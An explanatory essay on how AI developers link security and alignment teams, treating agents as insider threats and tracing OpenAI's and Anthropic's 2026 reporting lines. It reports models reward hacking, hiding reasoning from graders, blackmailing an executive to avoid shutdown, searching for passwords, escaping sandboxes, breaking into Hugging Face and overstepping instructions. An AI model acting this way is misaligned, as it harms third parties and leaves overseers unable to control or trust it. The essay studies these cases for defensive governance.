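# How AI developers connect their security teams and their alignment teams

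## What security teams and alignment teams do

Companies that build large AI models employ two groups of specialists to keep those models from causing serious harm. The security team protects the company's systems, data and models against theft, sabotage and intrusion. The alignment team researches whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and how to make it do so. Security is a long-established profession that banks and hospitals also hire for, whereas alignment is a young research field that exists only because of AI.

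For years, security and alignment teams could work with little contact. That became harder once developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let AI systems operate computers inside the developers' own networks, where a model can set off an alarm that the security team built to catch intruders.

### What a security team protects

An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The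 weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so copying them out takes time and leaves traces, which helps defenders.

Security staff also guard customer data, training code and employees' accounts, since a stolen account can give access to everything else. Know-how is harder to protect, because people can reveal a method in conversation or glimpse it on somebody's screen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who learns such a method saves a great deal of work. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole.

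Possible thieves range from petty criminals to intelligence services, and they include insiders, who are people or AI systems with authorised access that they could use to cause harm. No company defends equally well against all of them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described protections against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excluded states with novel methods of attack and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary, rates leading developers in general at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which is enough to stop a crime syndicate but not a determined state.

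The tools are mostly ones that any large technology company would recognise:

- **Access control** settles who may open what. At Anthropic a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, and the most powerful cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour.
- **Network limits** slow or block the movement of data. Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems and walls those systems off from one another, so that an attacker who breaks into one machine cannot wander into the next.
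- **Logging** keeps a central record of activity, which software searches for odd patterns.
- **Incident response** is the work that follows an alarm: finding the source, containing the damage and repairing the hole.

Many failures are mundane. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three at Anthropic, none of which involved a misbehaving AI. In March 2026, the company misconfigured its website software and revealed an unannounced model, then exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake. In April, an unauthorised group reached the new model through a contractor's access.

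### What an alignment team does

Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the developers' intentions, whether or not anyone instructed it. It can arise because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or a test by cheating instead of doing the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asks the model to forward an email that does not exist. The model should tell the user this, but a reward-hacking model writes the email itself and forwards it.

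Alignment teams spend much of their time testing models for deception, cheating and other unwanted conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company tested that model. One AI invented a user, supplied fake or isolated tools and tried to draw out bad behaviour from the model. A second AI scored the transcript on several dozen measures. Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios, and its researchers read a sample of the transcripts.

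Researchers also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. This is useful evidence, but a model can leave things out, so some researchers study the computations inside it, which is called interpretability. In one training episode of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signals that pointed to reasoning about how to hide certain actions from the grader, and none of this reasoning appeared in the chain of thought. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic also found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. This is a serious problem for the whole field, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests.

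Finally, alignment researchers change how models are trained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which staff noticed that a model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and that it added too many caveats because this earned a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

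To find out what such habits lead to, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated security exercises. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems) and attack other simulated machines. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The experiment covers one model in invented settings, but it suggests that a flaw in training can cause a security problem.

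Alignment researchers have also borrowed a practice from security. Security staff hire "red teams" to attack their own defences, and *Introducing Alignment Stress Testing at Anthropic* announced a group that would do the same to the company's alignment methods.

### The teams in between

The safeguards team works to prevent users from misusing a model, for example with filters and account investigations, while the security team works to prevent theft. In a May 2025 report on its stricter tier of protections, Anthropic distinguished software that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks a narrow class of harmful information from controls that keep the weights from leaving its systems. Both are needed because someone who wants help with a biological weapon could trick the model or steal it.

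Evaluation teams measure dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do if someone misused it, while alignment researchers are more interested in what it tends to do unprompted. Evaluation teams test, for example, how much a model helps people with virology or whether it can break into software. For some tests they use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability they are measuring. Developers also ask outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, to test their models or review their safety work.

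Safety governance staff handle the rules and documentation. Their central document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models and the protections it will apply. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to writing regular risk reports and seeking outside review of them. Governance also covers decision rights, meaning who may make a given decision, such as stopping a training run.

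### One unreleased model, seen by each team

Security and alignment teams can look at the same model very differently, as Mythos Preview shows. In early 2026 it was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, though newer models have since overtaken it. Until then, Anthropic had usually let staff use a new model as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Such use of a developer's own models inside the company, often before any release, is called internal deployment. Anthropic worried that a misaligned Mythos Preview might damage its systems from within, so it delayed internal deployment for the first time. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model while alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen checks side by side.

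Security's first concern was protecting the model's weights. Anthropic later described Mythos as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and such a model is easier to guard when fewer people and machines have access to it. The model might also try to steal the weights itself. During the 24 hours, security specialists pressed it to copy out model weights or to take root cryptographic keys, the master secrets on which other protections depend. It refused, and once it disclosed a malicious instruction to the user instead of following it. The model could also help security staff with their own work. Anthropic has since used its models to look for weak points in its own sandboxes.

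Alignment researchers needed the model to be widely used, which conflicted with keeping access tight. The behaviour they feared was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, so they wanted many sessions of different kinds. They replayed a week of real programming requests from inside the company, which helped but could not replace daily use by the whole staff. Anthropic acknowledged in its review of the exercise that restricting the model to a small group also narrowed the range of situations in which anyone saw it.

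Capability evaluators worried instead that the model might deliberately underperform and so look safer than it was. They also needed the helpful-only version, which complicates security because a copy without safeguards is more valuable to a thief than the finished product. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists such versions among the internal models that may need stronger protection than any model the public can use.

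Safeguards staff were concerned about misuse by future customers. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It was much less willing than its predecessor to assist with misuse, and attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often in Anthropic's adversarial tests. The company still decided against a general release and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Governance staff had to produce a written conclusion they could defend, and they concluded that the risk from misalignment was very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic stated that its scaling policy did not require its best-known decision about the model, which was to withhold general release.

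The 24-hour check found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, research leaders reviewed the result, and the first version went into internal use on 24 February. The model then behaved in ways the check had not predicted. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test job, it shut down every similar job across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted internal technical material on a public web page. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use the model. One day of testing could show whether the model would steal the weights when asked, but not how it would behave over weeks of ordinary work.

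### From chatbots to agents with credentials

None of this would have come up with a chatbot, which only produces text, leaving a person to decide what to do with it. A chatbot might deceive the reader or give dangerous advice, which alignment and safeguards staff would handle, but it has no account on the company's systems and cannot change a file. Security staff could therefore treat the model as an object to guard. RAND's 2024 study took this approach, covering only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Few events required both the security team, which protected the weights, and the alignment team, which studied the model's behaviour.

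An agent is a model that can run commands, edit files and use other software over a long series of steps, often with little human approval. To do this, it needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that prove permission to enter a system. These give it the kind of access that makes a human employee a possible insider threat. It also tends to get this access before the model's release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Some models may never be released. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported on an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than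 Mythos and that the company did not plan to release.

Anthropic's documents show that its view of the security risk from its own models changed within months. In February 2026 it described its security monitoring as a system for catching outside attackers and malicious human insiders that "may limit" a misaligned model as well. In early April the security team concluded that the company's traditional approaches to access and monitoring were no longer adequate for the use of autonomous agents. By the end of August, after incidents in which models under test had reached real outside computers, Anthropic listed its own models "hacking out of" its systems as a risk alongside the theft of model weights. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, now includes a plan to search internal records for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

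An episode from the Mythos Preview tests shows why neither team can manage this alone. When the model lacked a password for Slack or GitHub, which staff use to exchange messages and store code, it sometimes searched for one in the files and tools it could reach. Such attempts to get around a restriction appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. To a security analyst, a program that searches for passwords looks like an intruder, and the analyst can use the logs to find which machine and account it used. An alignment researcher can read the model's reasoning and knows what its training rewarded. Anthropic needed what it called "substantial investigation" to become fairly confident that the model had been using bad means to finish its task rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

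## The model as an insider: what carries over from human cases

Anthropic had to investigate at length before it could say why a model was searching for passwords. Employers often face the same uncertainty about their staff. Security professionals plan for this by treating anyone with authorised access as a possible source of harm, whatever that person intends, and arranging permissions and oversight accordingly. If this practice also covers AI agents, security and alignment teams can work from one description of the threat.

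### Harm without malice

The U.S. Department of Commerce defines insider risk as the risk that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. Applied to a company, this definition covers any insider whose use of authorised access harms the company's security, even without malice.

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, separates intentional insiders, who act for personal gain or out of a grievance, from careless ones and those who make an honest mistake. Many real cases fit none of these categories well. In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote workers to report over two weeks whether they had followed security rules. Two-thirds reported breaking a rule at least once. Of the knowing violations, 85% were meant to get a task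 done, obtain something the worker needed or help a colleague, and only 3% were meant to cause harm. Some workers may not have admitted to malice, but the difference between the two figures is large.

A model can resemble an employee who breaks a rule to finish the job. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking skill and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", which was to get the answers to the test. An investigator would have found no grievance or foreign paymaster. The event still meets the standard definition of an insider threat, so a security team can act on it without an alignment team first proving that the models had a hidden aim.

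*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) explicitly applies the insider concept to machines. Martin used to head the British government's authority for personnel security, and Mercer researches AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works for AI if "person" is changed to "entity". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that US agencies should test, monitor and, if necessary, disqualify models much as they do staff with security clearance. It was written on behalf of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Policy Network. It notes that most existing rules on insiders mention only persons or personnel, so programmes built on those rules may not cover models at all. CISA revised its main insider-threat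 guide in September 2026 without closing this gap. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not AI agents that have access themselves.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. This is a fair description of the damage, since a deleted database is lost whether a model or an employee deleted it, but it is less accurate about what an employer can do to manage the risk. Much of their evidence also comes from staged tests, which they acknowledge may not predict behaviour in real use.

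Maheshwari and colleagues propose a more practical way to connect the teams, in which developers ask the same three questions about a model and an employee: could it do the harm (means), is it inclined to (motive), and would it get the chance to do so undetected (opportunity)? For a model, capability evaluators can assess means, alignment researchers motive, and the security team opportunity. Maheshwari and colleagues expect lack of means to be the first of these reassurances to fail as models improve. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the evaluation organisation METR assessed models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic on these questions and concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to begin small rogue operations.

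### From vetting to removal

Before an employer trusts a new hire with secrets, it checks who the person is and what pressures they may be under. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies look into foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use and finances, since debt can make people easier to bribe. A model has no debts or relatives abroad, so Martin and Mercer suggest other checks: tests before deployment, the developer's published description of the model and an examination of its training data. In one respect a model is far easier to vet than a person, because automated tests can expose it to thousands of temptations in a day.

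An agent can pass those tests and still fail later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that has learned a subtly wrong version of its goals, passes every check and fails only in conditions that the tests did not cover. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true only because of how it defines the threat, and tests do catch many flaws. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment and then restored limited access.

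Human vetting also has a poor record against the worst cases. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, notes that Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow while working at the CIA, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Intelligence agencies therefore recheck cleared officers periodically, and Graves wants them to do the same with models whenever the training changes or researchers discover a new kind of failure. Models arguably need rechecking more than people do, because an update can replace a model overnight while the account name stays the same.

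Limiting access carries over with the least change. An agent, like an employee, should have only the permissions its work requires, and both tend to accumulate more over time. Software can issue an agent a credential for one task and withdraw it a minute later, which few employees would tolerate. But companies often choose AI because it can work through more material than people can, so, as Martin and Mercer observe, large-scale access "goes with the territory". Two-person approval, which requires a second employee to agree to a sensitive action, carries over badly. It works because two people seldom share the same temptation or blind spot, whereas two copies of one model have the same flaws.

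An employer can monitor what staff do on its systems but not what they think, while a developer can read a model's chain of thought and study its internal signals. Graves argues that an institution that could inspect a trusted model and chose not to would find that choice hard to defend later. But monitoring a model creates a difficulty that monitoring people does not. If training penalises what monitors find in the chain of thought, the model may learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Maheshwari and colleagues count at least two occasions when Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought.

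When an alarm points to an employee, the employer suspends their access, preserves the records and interviews them. Suspension and record-keeping also work for models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and reviewed transcripts from its training and testing. Interviewing a model is less useful, because its explanation of its conduct is just more output. Martin and Mercer caution against treating even a chain of thought as a literal record of how a model reached its conclusion, though they add that people's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable. The threat of dismissal or prison can deter an employee from theft, but deterrence largely doesn't work on a model, which has no salary or liberty to lose. A court can't hold a model to account either, so the company has to decide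 which person is responsible for what it does.

When an employee is removed, the employer takes back the badge and laptop, but the person keeps what they know. A retired model takes nothing with it unless someone has copied the weights, but its work stays behind. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could corrupt the code or data its developer uses to train the next one, so deleting the misaligned model might not end the problem.

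Graves recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it threatened to expose him. A few months earlier, Martin and Mercer had thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner was about to decommission it. Graves notes that Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model. The experiment's scenario was contrived, but it gives developers a reason to keep watching a model until they have withdrawn its access.

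### A hundred developers and a hundred agents

The biggest difference between a human insider and a model is that the model can run as many copies. Suppose a company employs 100 developers, who each complete 1,000 tasks a month. One of them deploys unreviewed code in one out of every 100 tasks, and the other 99 never do. A second company has 100 agents that complete the same number of tasks, but they all run the same model, and each deploys unreviewed code in one out of every 10,000 tasks. Both companies can expect ten incidents a month.

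| | 100 developers | 100 agents, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected incidents per month | 10 | 10 |
| Workers with at least one incident | 1 | about 10 |
| Expected incidents after replacing those workers | 0 | 10 |
| Monthly work lost by removing the cause | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost per incident above which removal pays | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Individual records would mislead the second company. Each agent has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of completing 1,000 tasks without an incident, so about 90 of the 100 agents will finish the month with a clean record even though they all have the same flaw. Replacing the other ten with new copies would be quick but would achieve nothing, because the new copies would have the flaw too.

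If an average incident costs $20,000, each company loses $200,000 a month. The first will give up $10,000 of work to stop those losses. The second would have to give up $1 million of work, at least until it found a substitute, so on these figures it keeps a model it knows is flawed. Because acting would be so expensive, its managers also have a reason to explain the incidents away.

The second company has options short of removing the model. Suppose that eight of the ten incidents occur in the 5% of tasks that involve deploying code. If people did those tasks instead, the company would lose $50,000 of agent work but avoid $160,000 of damage. Retraining the model may also save money. A two-week pause costs $500,000 in lost work, but if the retrained model causes 90% fewer incidents, the company recovers that in about three months.

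The company can also restart the agent from the moment before an incident and see what happens, which no employer can do with a person. If the agent breaks the rule in 50 of 1,000 reruns, the rate in that situation is about 5%. If a retrained version never breaks it in another 1,000, the company can be 95% confident that the new rate in that situation is below about 0.3%. About 30,000 ordinary work tasks without an incident would give the same confidence that the overall rate had dropped below one in 10,000. The 100 agents complete that many in nine days, while a single developer would need two and a half years. These calculations assume that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test and that next month's tasks resemble this month's.

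They also assume that incidents happen independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can cause errors in every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement may then look like confirmation. If two human reviewers each miss 5% of bad code changes and their errors are independent, both will miss the same change only once in 400 times. If the second reviewer is instead a copy of the first and misses the same changes, the pair will miss one in 20, no better than one reviewer alone.

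Using a model from another vendor as the second reviewer helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five different models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from several vendors check one another, comparing this to colleagues who notice a co-worker's misconduct. This is a sensible precaution, but these findings make it weaker than the comparison suggests.

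Copies do not always act alike, though. In the Hugging Face case, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unapproved message board from separate sandboxes. OpenAI found that some agents read the board, recognised the activity as hacking and declined to take part. In later tests, it also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. One bad instance is still a reason to suspect every copy, but how strongly depends on the instructions and tools each copy works with. Likewise, good conduct in the finished product is weak evidence of how the same weights will behave in a bare test environment.

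### Habits that mislead each team

Martin and Mercer complain that personnel-security specialists mostly ignore AI insiders and that AI experts mostly ignore insider risk. Neither group can apply its usual methods to the other's subject without adapting them.

Security teams tend to close a case once they have revoked the intruder's credentials and fixed the hole. That is often enough to stop a thief, but with a model it can leave the cause untouched, because the next copy starts work with the same tendencies. OpenAI's security staff blocked one route and rebuilt the affected server in early July 2026, but agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished. Security staff may also read too much into a good record, as the 90 agents with clean records show.

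Alignment researchers tend to think in averages. Cutting a bad behaviour from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000 is a good research result, but in the example above it still leaves ten incidents a month, one of which might expose the model weights. Researchers may also consider an incident closed once the model is retrained. Graves points out that an organisation must still work out what the earlier version influenced. For a developer, this means tracing the code that version changed and the credentials it saw, and keeping its weights so that investigators can rerun the incident.

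Both teams can also look for the wrong insider. Martin and Mercer stress that outsiders or disloyal employees can manipulate an AI system, so the model may be the tool of a human insider. A security analyst may search for a person when the model acted unprompted, and an alignment researcher may search for a flaw in training when an employee told the model to act. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a record of the model's instructions and who gave them, along with the model's access logs and training history.

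## Reporting lines: who answers to whom

When a model causes an incident, the security team has the access logs and the alignment team has the training records. If both teams report to the same manager, that manager can order them to share what they know. If the only boss they have in common is the chief executive, sharing depends on goodwill, a written procedure or an emergency serious enough to involve the chief executive.

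Outsiders can see only part of the reporting lines. Developers publish policies that describe committees and approvals, but managers' names often become public only when one of them leaves. Several managers left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and a leaked memo, press reports and the company's denials from those weeks show its safety management in fair detail, but not its security management.

### OpenAI's safety teams before the reorganisation

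OpenAI has had several safety teams with similar names. The best known was Superalignment, which worked from 2023 on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it until May 2024, when both left and OpenAI dissolved the team (The National, *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat*, 2024). Leike blamed the company's priorities, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. A later team, Mission Alignment, lasted until February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

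OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the team responsible for testing models, forecasting risks and reporting regularly to a group of senior staff. The team also had to consult others, including Security and Superalignment, and gather their recommendations, so at least on paper, security and alignment advice came together in a team below senior management.

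That team rarely kept a leader for long. Aleksander Madry ran it until OpenAI reassigned him in mid-2024, and two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the work. Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting. In December 2025, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000 for a new head (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It filled the post in early 2026.

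### July 2026: safety moves under research

On 10 July 2026, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese was already head of alignment and a vice president of research. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

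Heidecke's job had included model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Before July, alignment work was apparently split between Heidecke and Glaese, and the change put both parts under one person.

Chen gave coordination as the reason. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and he told staff that safety work had become harder to coordinate than ever. He also told Wired that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. That week OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which it said showed worrying misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. An obvious objection is that Glaese now manages both the research and the people who may need to delay it. Stan notes that this was the second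 time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

The reorganisation was not a response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not connect its own models to the break-in until 20 July, ten days after Wired published the memo's contents.

The reorganisation, as Zeff described it, does not cover the security team either. Glaese can settle a disagreement between alignment researchers and the people who assess catastrophic risks, but nothing in Zeff's account suggests that Glaese could also tell the security team to hand over its logs or halt an investigation. A newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, puts Chen directly above Glaese, which is plausible because Chen wrote the memo, but Zeff does not confirm it. If the post is right and security does not also report to Chen, the lowest-ranking manager over both security and alignment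 is someone in the company's top leadership.

| Function at OpenAI | Head, as of August 2026 | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mia Glaese | Mark Chen, on one unconfirmed account |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, under the July memo |
| Assessment of cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Several research leaders, whom OpenAI did not name | Saachi Jain |
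| Security | Not part of the reported change | Not part of the reported change |

Some of these entries may change. Stan reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. In August, a company spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" without the word "interim". Either OpenAI had made the appointment permanent or the spokesperson shortened the title. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization". Neither Zeff nor the spokesperson said where the safeguards staff belonged in the organization.

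### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned stock-market listing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the restructuring by promising closer integration of research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

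OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets on or around 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

The outlets that had repeated the Financial Times story responded differently to OpenAI's denial. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said that, as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) kept the original article below a correction and acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

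In both accounts, specialists in different subjects lead the assessment of catastrophic risks, and Constantin treats this as undisputed. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a team and whether OpenAI changed more than one person's job. The scale of the change is also uncertain, since Engadget's original text referred to staff cuts, while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

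The dispute is partly about the word "team". If several subject leaders report straight to Jain and nobody heads Preparedness as such, OpenAI can reasonably call them a team, and so can a reporter who writes that OpenAI split the team up. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that the company still had a head of Preparedness, so the loss of that post was recent. For security and alignment, it matters more who combines the two groups' recommendations, which the Preparedness team had to collect into one report in 2023. Constantin's criticism is that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has it, but Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and the spokesperson did not say who puts the combined assessment together.

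The list of subjects has a gap too. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company sorts severe risks into four groups:

- cyber offence, meaning models that help with or carry out serious attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people, for example in elections
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model

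The spokesperson mentioned leaders for cyber risks and for biology and chemistry. Loss of control includes self-improvement, but it also includes deception and evasion of oversight, for which the spokesperson mentioned no leader. OpenAI calls its risk levels for those two exploratory. Glaese's alignment staff may well be responsible for them. Still, this is a poor area in which to leave responsibility unclear, because OpenAI most needs both its security records and its alignment research when a model evades its controls.

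In the spokesperson's statement, "cybersecurity" refers to research on what models can do, such as how well they hack. The staff who defend OpenAI's own network do a different job, so the fact that a research leader for cyber risks reports to Jain does not show that the security team also reports to Jain.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

The teams sit below the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group reviews whether the protections around a model are strong enough, but it can only recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

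OpenAI's advisory group probably sees evidence on both security and alignment, at least before a release. Its recommendations cover how to deploy a model safely and securely, and the 2023 framework called for the Preparedness team to send it reports that drew on Security and Superalignment. Before a release, OpenAI also writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk, using the group's recommendations and any from outside experts.

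The advisory group is less certain to review models that never leave the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate protections before deployment, but only a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's August post on the incident does not mention the advisory group, so readers cannot tell whether the group had reviewed the model or heard of any early warning.

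In late May an internal OpenAI team saw early warnings: an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI has not identified the team. If it belonged to research or safety, the July reorganisation would not have solved this problem, because the team would still have had to pass the information to the people running the security response.

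OpenAI addressed this with a procedure rather than a shared manager. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers together. In urgent cases, this probably helps more than any change to reporting lines, since nobody has to wait for a shared manager to learn of the problem. It helps less with less urgent decisions, such as whether a pattern of small incidents should delay the next model, which still have to go up through management.

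Sandhini Agarwal led the advisory group, OpenAI's main one on severe risks, in April 2025, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by the newsletter Obsolete. Axios reports that Agarwal left the company in July 2026, but not whether Agarwal still led the group by then or who leads it now. Within about six weeks, OpenAI lost Agarwal and its head of safety systems, and its head of Preparedness left that post. A policy can stay in place through such turnover, but the people applying it would be new to one another in the months after the company's most serious known incident.

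The board's Safety and Security Committee has both subjects in its name, but a finding by one of the research leaders would normally pass through Jain, the advisory group and the company's leadership before reaching it. Each of them decides what to pass on. Security findings presumably travel by a separate route. Unless the committee asks for the underlying evidence, it may be the first body to receive both accounts and the one furthest from the facts. These arrangements could change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

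### Anthropic's council and Trust

The public log of changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) contains more useful information about oversight than about management. It does not list the heads of security, alignment or safeguards, or describe the reporting lines between them. The research leaders who reviewed the result of the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview did see security and alignment evidence together, but that was one exceptional day and is weak evidence of how the company handles routine disagreements.

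In October 2024 Anthropic announced plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. Senior executives would sponsor the council, which would check the programmes against laws, contracts, internal policies and common industry practice. The plans were explicitly non-binding and treated security in the traditional sense of protection against intruders and disloyal staff. They gave the council no stated role in reviewing alignment evidence. That was understandable in 2024, when few models had credentials of their own. But a council still working from the same description in 2026 might not be told if a model had learned in training to look for passwords.

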